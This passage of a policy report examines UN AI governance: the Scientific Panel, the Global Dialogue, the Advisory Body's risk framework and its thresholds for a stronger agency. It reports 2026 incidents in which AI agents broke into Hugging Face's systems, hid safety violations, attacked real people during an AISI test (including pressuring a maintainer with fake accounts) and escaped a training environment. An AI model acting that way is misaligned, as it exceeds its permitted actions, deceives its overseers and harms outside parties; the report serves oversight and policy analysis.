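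The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more pointed in its first short paper on a single subject, which dealt with a security breach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, when they breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's assessment on 21 September. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

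The experts blamed the incident on neglect of basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. The Advisory Body had recommended that a panel issue special reports when new risks emerged, and this paper was an early example. It appeared within months of the incident, so the long delay before the panel's first report seems to have come mostly from setting up the panel rather than from the pace of the experts' work.

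### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while the co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. On either count, far more countries took part than had joined any of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's chart.

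Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. The delegations differed on human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI governance grounded in international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in their statements.

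Silence in one statement is awkward for the Advisory Body, though it does not amount to opposition. Its members had reported that the principle anchoring AI governance in human rights and other international law drew the strongest support in their consultations, including from governments. They had also made furthering human rights part of the dialogue's purpose. People who answer a UN consultation on AI are probably more committed to human rights than the average foreign ministry, and governments may support a principle more readily there than in a formal statement.

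The delegations agreed more on access to AI and on helping countries build the skills to govern it. According to the article, this was where the dialogue could deliver real commitments. The article found much less in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace and security. A forum whose members mostly lack leading AI companies will naturally spend much of its time on access. That is useful, and it corrects the neglect the Advisory Body complained about, but it does little to restrain the companies.

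The dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary records what participants said but doesn't commit any government to it. But Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should use the dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for the most capable AI systems and common methods of verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027.

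### Standards, money, data and an office

The standards exchange was a response to the rapid growth in AI standards. By the members' count, the main international bodies had published 3 by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, without agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The members wanted a place where the organisations that write standards could compare their work, not more standards written by the UN, and suggested that those organisations hold a summit. The ITU and its two main counterparts, ISO and IEC, have since built their shared database and held a summit in Seoul in December 2025. The exchange was probably the easiest of the remaining recommendations to carry out, because the organisations already existed and funded themselves.

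The fund would help pay for the capacity network, which would link training centres and let researchers share computing power that would otherwise sit idle. The members had in mind enough computing power for poor countries to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. They did not promise these countries the means to compete with the largest AI companies.

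The advisory body estimated that closing the gap would cost between 350 million and 1 billion dollars a year, including donated services. That was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The report contains a discouraging precedent for raising the money, since companies had given the UN's Joint SDG Fund only 83,155 dollars since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of 3 billion dollars for the AI fund, but the countries able to pay for it have promised only to consider voluntary options.

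The data framework would have covered the text, images and records that developers use to train AI. The members proposed common definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. They also proposed data trusts, in which an independent party manages data for the people who supplied it. They specified that the framework would create no new legal rights. The compact instead asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance in general. That subject is much broader than AI training, and the group may well settle less than the framework would have.

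The UN set up the office quickly, partly because most of it already existed. In January 2025 Gill's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and he stayed on as its head. The members had wanted a small office for AI alone that would act as "glue" between the other six proposals. The new office has a broader portfolio and, so far, fewer proposals to connect. The staff who supported the Advisory Body gained a permanent institution as a result, although governments had invited Guterres in the compact to propose one.

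## How the Advisory Body judged AI risk, and why it did not propose an international agency

The Advisory Body's members considered an international agency with the power to monitor AI and enforce rules on it, but decided not to propose one yet. Their reasons were mostly practical, but the way they classified risk probably also made an agency seem less urgent.

### Who could be hurt, and where

The members thought a complete list of AI risks would be "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses keep changing. In the UN's final report they took what they called a vulnerability-based approach. They started with who could be harmed and where, rather than with what could go wrong, as most lists of risks do. They then asked who should be accountable. They grouped the harms into those affecting individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

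This reveals harms that a list of technical failures can hide. A hiring program may make few mistakes overall, but most of them may affect one group of applicants. The members also counted underuse of AI as a risk, since patients lose out if their clinic can't afford a useful diagnostic tool, even though no system has failed. They used children as their main example and relayed a proposal for compulsory assessments of how AI systems affect children.

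Loss of control over AI systems fits this approach badly. If a system escapes its developers and nobody can stop it, everyone may be at risk, so identifying who is at risk helps a government very little. The government needs to know what the system can do, how it escaped and whether anyone can shut it down. None of the examples under the four headings covers loss of control. The closest are "loss of human autonomy", which the members listed beside manipulation and nudging, and AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems.

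The members wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its evolution, and they used this as an argument for global governance. They also described their framework as open-ended, so later users could add to it. But a framework organised around victims leads most naturally to policies that protect or equip people, such as rights and training. The need for an inspectorate, which monitors the source of a danger, is easier to see in a list of risks sorted by cause.

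### The Global Pulse Check

At the members' request, Gill's office polled experts on AI risk between 13 and 25 May 2024, in what it called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. 348 people from 68 countries answered. The main question was how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, and 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned.

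The office also asked about 14 specific dangers. Among respondents, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, for instance through disinformation. The figure was 75 per cent for the use of AI by states in armed conflict, 74 per cent for inequality arising from who owns and controls AI, and 72 per cent for malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The two lowest figures were 42 per cent for unintended actions by autonomous AI systems, including loss of human control, and 38 per cent for unintended interactions among AI systems, such as trading programs that cause a crash.

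The poll covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". It also measured concern, which mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the answers cannot be converted into probabilities. The result therefore does not show that experts thought loss of control unlikely. Given the short horizon, 42 per cent is arguably quite high.

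The sample has limits too. Gill's office invited people from its own networks and the members', including people who had taken part in the expert sessions, and then asked early respondents to suggest others. Half the respondents came from the UN's Western group of countries, and just over a third reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. Women rated all 14 dangers higher than men did, so a different mix of people would have produced different totals. The sample was well spread by region and gender, and the members called it strong and balanced, but it mostly captured the views of people already in touch with the UN or with somebody who was.

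On a five-point scale, respondents from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 on average, against 2.95 for those inside it. Only one other danger, inaccurate information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, produced a slightly bigger gap. The poll gives little support to the common view that loss of control is a preoccupation of rich countries. The regional difference is also surprising because Manyika had described the members from the South as optimists about AI.

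### Why there was no agency

The members used "agency" to mean an organisation with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. They gave two main reasons for not recommending one. Their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for it, and they had found little interest among governments in "an expensive new organization". They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

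Governments' lack of enthusiasm shows that an agency would have been hard to create, but not that it was unnecessary. The other reason is more relevant to whether an agency was needed, but it is slightly odd coming from the members. Guterres had invited them to consider an agency's functions, form and timetable, so they were the people most clearly expected to work out the case for one and test it.

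Artigas, the co-chair, gave a more confident explanation at a panel during the Summit of the Future, saying the group felt that existing frameworks were enough to accomplish its goals, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. That may be true of the goals the group had set itself, which leaned towards shared knowledge and wider access. But on the same panel Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called loss of control the biggest challenge in governing AI, and no existing global body had the authority to inspect an AI developer.

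The members expected their answer to change if the dangers became "more serious, and more concentrated". They listed six functions for a future agency: setting safety standards, monitoring systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, investigating incidents, verifying that countries met their obligations, coordinating emergency responses and promoting peaceful uses of AI.

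They were also less cautious about weapons. They wrote that AI should not automate decisions to kill and urged governments to act on a call by Guterres and the president of the Red Cross to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They were willing to ask for binding law where they saw a specific danger and some 120 countries already supported a treaty.

### What they took from older institutions

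The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Guterres had named as a possible model, helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept inspections to show that they aren't building weapons. The members thought the analogy with AI was limited. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of what is needed. AI is a loose term for many technologies, and private companies hold some of the most powerful systems. The members also expected that weapons made with AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or hard to hide.

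This argument is convincing for AI that anyone can download and adapt. It is less convincing for the most advanced systems, which a few companies build in very large data centres that are easier to find than a copied file. An inspectorate for the largest training projects would therefore be more like the IAEA than one for all AI would be. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows that the comparison is still used in politics.

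The members advised against looking for the single best model, and took something from each of several institutions.

| Institution | How it works | What the members took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Scientists assess the state of research for governments | Governments need a shared understanding of a problem before they can agree on a response |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Experts from industry and government write safety standards, and countries restrict market access for those who ignore them | Technical experts can write strong standards if breaking them has a commercial cost |
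| Financial Action Task Force | Governments review one another's controls on money laundering, without a treaty | Damage to reputation can make countries and companies comply |
| Financial Stability Board | Finance officials and international organisations watch for dangers to the whole financial system | A nimble group can monitor severe risks and give warning |
| IAEA | Inspectors check nuclear activities under agreements with 182 states, and the Security Council may act against violators | Severe risks may need inspection, and sharing benefits gives countries a reason to accept it |
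| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Countries pool money, researchers and equipment | Sharing resources widens access to research |

The members consider aviation an imperfect guide because aircraft are a mature technology and their civil uses are easy to tell from military ones. But the aviation and finance examples suggest an arrangement between a discussion forum and an inspectorate. Countries could, for instance, agree on safety tests and keep AI systems that had not passed them out of their markets.

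The finance examples are also awkward for the members because both bodies began as the kind of small group that the members criticised in AI for leaving out 118 countries. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and the G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009. The members admired both for their speed and flexibility. The task force's recommendations became widely accepted later. Having a small group write rules first and win wider support afterwards may be a realistic route for AI too, though it is hardly fair to the countries that join late.

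### Three thresholds for thinking again

The members suggested three developments that might justify starting work on a stronger institution. The first was the prospect that somebody would develop "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI systems. The second was the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. The third was any sign of "superintelligence", which they said was not present in the AI of 2024.

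The Advisory Body left the decision to the member states. The Scientific Panel could commission research on the question, and governments could share reports of serious incidents at the policy dialogue. But the Advisory Body gave nobody the job of announcing that the world had crossed a threshold, and the panel can't easily do so because its reports have to be non-prescriptive.

Evidence would also be hard to get, because companies hold most of the information about the most advanced systems and the members proposed only that governments voluntarily share reports of incidents. The wording is also loose enough that a worried scientist could have said in 2024 that the prospect of uncontrollable AI already existed, while a sceptic could deny it until a system escaped control. The members did not define superintelligence or say which qualities would suggest it.

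The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the members' warning that, because AI systems are fast, opaque and autonomous, "waiting for a threat to emerge" may mean that any response comes too late. The first threshold allows for this, because the prospect of an event is enough to meet it. But an untraceable system would already be in use when it met the second.

### The thresholds in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, had a serious incident in July 2026 while testing AI agents' hacking skills. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)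 confirms that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of the company's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) wrote in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been active long enough that AISI called their activity "sustained". The staff had deliberately made the test permissive, with internet access on and some safeguards off, so the test is weak evidence of how often the same model would misbehave in ordinary use.

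It is harder to say whether the agents were uncontrollable. People could still shut them down, but the agents had ignored the limits of their task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

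Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seemed to believe that nothing was real. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are simulated can do as much damage as one that means harm.

There were other incidents that year. The Scientific Panel had found that the conditions for losing control were present together when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It is now hard to deny at least a prospect of uncontrollable systems, so on a plain reading the first threshold has been met, though no government is obliged to agree or to act if it does.

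The second threshold has probably not been met, since investigators knew who was running the agents in both the AISI and the Hugging Face incidents. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If such an agent kept running after losing any link to the people who started it, it would be the kind of case the members had in mind.

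No one can apply the third threshold as it stands. Its key word has even changed meaning in American politics. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports President Trump's September announcement that US documents would call AI in general "super intelligence".

OpenAI has since proposed something more precise. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Progress would be measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

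A number is easier to apply than "qualities that suggest" superintelligence, though a score for predicting text may miss dangerous skills that a model picks up in later training. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. This is also a better test than the members' test because somebody can check it before anything goes wrong. But OpenAI's plan is incomplete in much the same way as the UN's thresholds. Constantin noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

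### Too weak, or too early?

Critics who worry about extreme risk can argue that the members proposed too little. An AI system's goals emerge from training, and developers can't yet check them reliably. A company that slows down to be careful then loses ground to its rivals, and OpenAI itself said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". If so, voluntary promises will not hold for long. Training programmes and an annual dialogue will not change that, but an institution that could verify everyone's restraint might. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

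Global Partners Digital (GPD), the group behind the 2023 civil society letter, also found the final report too modest, but for a different reason. It thought the members had abandoned their principle that form should follow function and had settled for filling gaps in existing arrangements. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) called for the UN to build up risk monitoring and common standards before working on access to AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was still making a similar complaint about the UN two years later. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

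The opposite objection is that an agency would be premature or harmful. Trump made it most bluntly, telling the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he said had not come true (Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The comparison is a poor argument because climate forecasts, unlike the incidents of 2026, are not evidence about AI.

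There are better reasons to be cautious about an agency. The members thought there was a high probability of technical breakthroughs that would transform the field, and if small models became dangerous, an agency designed to inspect giant data centres would miss the threat. An agency could also entrench the leading countries by making it harder for others to build advanced AI. GPD feared that even the small AI office the members proposed would be more centralised and closed than the UN's existing forums, and that worry would be greater with an agency that had enforcement powers. An agency would also be unable to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic if the United States refused to join.

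The last point is the strongest, and it probably justified the members' decision not to call for an agency in September 2024, but it is a weaker excuse for not designing one. They could have worked out an agency's form, membership and timetable while advising governments to wait, which would have addressed their own worry about responding too late. Negotiations are slow even when governments agree on the aim. By the members' own account, the rules on chemical weapons took from 1899 to 1993 to become a full ban.

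Guterres has since asked for more than his advisers recommended. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Governments that take up his request can start from the Advisory Body's list of six functions, but they will still have to decide who would run an oversight body, who would pay for it and what it could do to a company that refused an inspection.
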